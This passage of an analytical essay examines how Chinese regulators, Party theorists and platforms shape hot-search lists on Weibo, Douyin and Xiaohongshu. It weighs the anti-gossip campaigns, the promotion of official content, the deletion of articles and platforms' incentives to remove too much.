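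Regulators also lack an agreed measure of how much gossip there is. Wu and Wang say that marketing and entertainment gossip take up more than 60% of hot-search places. iResearch puts entertainment at 36.3% of topics on Weibo in 2025, 45.5% on Douyin and 20.1% on Toutiao. Both studies could be right, because Wu and Wang include marketing and count places rather than topics, and the two studies may classify topics differently. A cap on entertainment would depend on such choices. If officials limited it to 30% of a list, for example, someone would have to decide whether to classify news of an actor's kidnapping as entertainment or crime.

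According to iResearch, the CAC nonetheless told platforms in November 2025 to make "reasonable" improvements to the balance of content on their main lists. In their English abstract, Wu and Wang suggest a cap on entertainment, but in the article itself they mostly want platforms to set their own balance and publish the figures. Readers could then at least see what balance a platform had chosen.

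#### Xiaohongshu without a list

In March 2026, users noticed that Xiaohongshu's hot-search list had disappeared from its search page. Many outside the company suspected this was a delayed result of the September 2025 penalty for celebrity trivia. The entertainment writer Zhao Jianyi (2026) writes in *在这里，普通观众夺回了剧评的主动权* that the list had grown from 10 topics to 20 and then 50, and that celebrities took up about half of it.

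Many users welcomed the change as a sign of respect for their choices. Zhao thinks ordinary viewers gained influence over discussion of television dramas, because stars and leading bloggers had lost a place where traffic gathered. For example, a middle-aged man's analysis of a Korean romance received more than 23,000 likes.

But users now had only their home feed and the search box, and Zhao argues that this made their information cocoons worse. People saw reviews that matched their taste, and those who were not interested in a drama might never hear of it. Crowds could still turn on a work, even over an unconfirmed accusation that it insulted women. Zhao bases the claim about cocoons on observation and did not compare feeds before and after March. But if Xiaohongshu did drop its list to satisfy regulators, their campaign against gossip may have undermined their efforts to reduce cocoons.

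### Who should choose what rises

Party theorists go further than Yu and want more official content as well as less gossip. Jiang Junming argues that human editors used to decide what people read, and that many of them were Party members or officials who understood their political duty. Software now does much of that work, and it learns that users are "not interested" in official messages from what they click. Jiang would give these messages more weight, grade information by quality and push a set amount of material that a person does not like when that person's thinking seems to have become fixed.

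Clicks are a poor guide to the value of some information. A notice about contaminated tap water may get few likes but still deserve to rank above news of a film star's holiday. People of almost any political view would accept an editor's decision to promote it, because readers who miss it could be harmed. That reasoning does not extend easily to praise for the Party's achievements, which readers can miss without the same harm.

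Jiang also admits that promotion can backfire. When official messages reach too few people, departments tend to repeat them, which makes the messages seem more coercive and some of the public rebellious. Jiang proposes livelier writing and using algorithms to match it to each reader's interests. But stories that became attractive enough would need less extra weight, and giving extra weight to those that didn't could provoke the reaction Jiang describes.

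A more appealing official argument concerns unknown creators. *让“出彩”者“出圈”* (Huo Minhan, 2026), an article in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, describes a cleaner who typed a book manuscript on a phone, a student who sang Huangmei opera in a dormitory and a Miao farmer who recorded traditional crafts. China has about 1.62 billion short-video creator accounts, so such people would struggle to find an audience without recommendation software. This is a good reason for platforms to give newcomers a chance in the feed, and they could do so without favouring any political message.

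#### The list as a source of information for the state

Wu and Wang's argument about government conflicts with part of their own programme. They say that a healthy hot-search list shows officials what worries people and gives them a cheap warning of problems, but that if companies buy the top places, officials get a false picture and may set the wrong priorities. Wu and Wang compare a discussion of rural teachers' pay in March 2024, which fell down the list quickly, with a star's romance, which stayed at the top for 72 hours.

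Political steering can damage the same signal. If a platform demotes complaints about a late flood warning, officials in the capital may believe that the warning worked. Promoting cheerful stories from the same county can mislead them further. Officials have other sources, including the platforms' logs, but the public list no longer serves the purpose that Wu and Wang value.

Wu and Wang propose that platforms keep separate, permanently pinned lists for national affairs and social issues, and perhaps add a section of editors' picks. This would reduce the damage, because readers could see which items came from editors and which from users' searches. But Wu and Wang also want inspectors to check whether algorithms reduce the weight given to mainstream values, which would bring political judgement back into the ranking.

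Li Biao, Cao Shiyu and Zhang Hanwen (2024), in *平台热搜的“注意力配置”*, seek a middle position. They see the list as a way to allocate attention to risks and want a transparent measure of heat based on public value. Transparency would make hidden payments and hidden orders easier to notice. Public value is harder to build into the measure because someone has to score it. A parent may score a food poisoning case at a school much higher than a local official who fears for his job.

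Official approval also affects whether one subject's dominance counts as a problem. Japanese prime minister Takaichi Sanae's remarks about Taiwan in November 2025 had led to more than 1,000 topics on Weibo, Douyin and Toutiao by mid-January. iResearch reports that central media led the coverage, and it praises the result as a sign of national consensus. A possible war matters more to the public than a private quarrel, so the different reactions are defensible. But this means Yu objects to the quarrel because it is unimportant, rather than because it crowded out other subjects, and people will disagree about what is important.

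#### Complaints about good news

Some Chinese bloggers object to the uplifting stories themselves. In *脸都不要了，这种新闻也能拿来感动全网？*, an essay that China Digital Times archived, 竹不倒 (2026) complains of "wholesale" emotion. The blogger thinks the media have stopped interviewing people and produce heart-warming stories to show their political position and gain traffic. In *新时代的六尺巷？央视又翻车了？*, 亮见 (2026) criticises state television for praising an act of generosity before anyone had settled whether the person was giving something up or only giving it back. The blogger calls this propaganda rather than news.

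Both complaints are about checking facts, and neither shows that good news crowds other stories out of the top places. An archive of critical writing is also not a fair sample of users. There appears to be no published survey of what people think of the pinned positive-energy item.

People also fake good news. In July 2026 the CAC announced penalties for accounts that had invented rescues, including one in which a Bentley driver helped newlyweds stranded on a motorway. It accused the accounts of using "false positive energy" to win trust, according to 钛媒体's *中央网信办从严处置一批短视频内容标注不规范的账号和平台* (2026). Creators fake both scandals and rescues because platforms reward such stories, so giving uplifting stories extra weight would increase the need for fact-checking.

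The best available survey gives little evidence of what people think about steering hot-search lists. iResearch, which questioned 1,167 people in late 2025 (it gives two different dates for the survey), does not report asking whether the state, the company or users' searches should decide the order. About 70% wanted prompt news of sudden events, 67% wanted timely and truthful information, and 42% wanted a place where people could discuss topics freely. Everyone in the sample already used hot-search lists, so the results leave out people who had stopped using them.

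### Vague rules and missing news

Critics of censorship argue that the powers used against gossip are also used to hide accidents, protests and complaints. The leaked orders support this claim for the period around 2020. More recent evidence mostly concerns deleted articles rather than demoted topics, although deleting posts also reduces discussion of a topic.

China Digital Times keeps an archive of such articles. Its *【404文库】中国数字时代2026年11月404文章统计* (2026) lists 39 added in November 2026, including some about Jing Shuren, a man sentenced after demanding unpaid wages, and some about the suicide of an associate professor at Yan'an University. China Digital Times had added 31 in September. Six of these were about a woman from Beijing who was found in Shandong 26 years after she went missing, and they raised questions about trafficking and official responsibility. Two were about a car-lamp factory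 in Changzhou, where 107 new workers resisted pressure to leave or move to other production lines.

*中國數字時代 404 文庫 2026 年 9 月收錄的被刪文章* (2026), a digest by the community site anoni.net, describes the archive's limits. Of the 31 articles collected in September, 29 came from WeChat and none from Weibo. The editors collect only a small part of what disappears, and a few authors may have removed their own work under pressure. The archive records that a link is dead, but not who deleted the article or why.

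Even so, these cases weaken the claim that less gossip would mean more serious news. Wu and Wang blame commerce when a discussion of teachers' pay sinks. Commerce is less likely to explain why an article about a wage protest disappears, and removing a film star from the list would not bring that article back.

Human Rights Watch reports a case that is hard to justify under the published categories. In May 2026 WeChat suspended several channels with LGBT content after they reported how the research office of China's Supreme People's Court had responded to a petition about legal protection from discrimination. In June WeChat suspended the channel of a Beijing centre that supports victims of violence, citing "relevant regulations" without details. In Human Rights Watch's *China* (2026), the researcher Yalkun Uluyol attributes such censorship to growing repression and official fear of grassroots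 movements. WeChat's actual reasons remain unknown, which is part of the complaint, because the centre cannot correct a fault without knowing what it is.

#### Why platforms remove too much

A platform does not need to share the government's views to delete too much. Suppose that a disputed post would earn it 100 yuan in advertising, and that leaving it up could lead to a fine of 500,000 yuan if officials decided it was an illegal rumour. On money alone, keeping the post makes sense only if:

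chance of a fine × 500,000 < 100

The chance therefore has to be below 1 in 5,000. A reviewer with a minute to decide can rarely be that sure, and vague definitions make it harder. The imbalance remains even though real decisions also involve the platform's reputation and most disputed posts never lead to a fine.

Defenders of broad rules reasonably reply that people who spread rumours or sell rankings would quickly find the gaps in a precise list, and that laws in many countries use open terms such as "reasonable" or "misleading". Courts usually clarify those terms as they decide cases. But Chinese platforms mostly learn what "hyping" means from campaign notices and regulatory summonses, so courts have little opportunity to narrow the term.

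Regulators can also punish a platform for hiding too much, as they did with Weibo in 2020, but that case involved a famous company and a national scandal. Ordinary authors have much less protection. The anoni.net digest found no clause in the Ecosystem Provisions that requires a platform to notify authors when it acts against their posts or lets authors object.

The July 2026 draft of the basic internet regulation would improve this by requiring platforms to accept appeals and provide human customer service. Large platforms would have 24 hours to deal with complaints, reports and appeals about banned or harmful content. The deadline could help an author whose post was removed by mistake. It would also apply to removal demands, including those from a company trying to get rid of an unpaid supplier's complaint, and a hurried reviewer might think deletion was safer in both cases. An appeal would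 help less when a topic had dropped from rank 4 to rank 30, because every post would still be online and the platform might not have told anyone that it had intervened.
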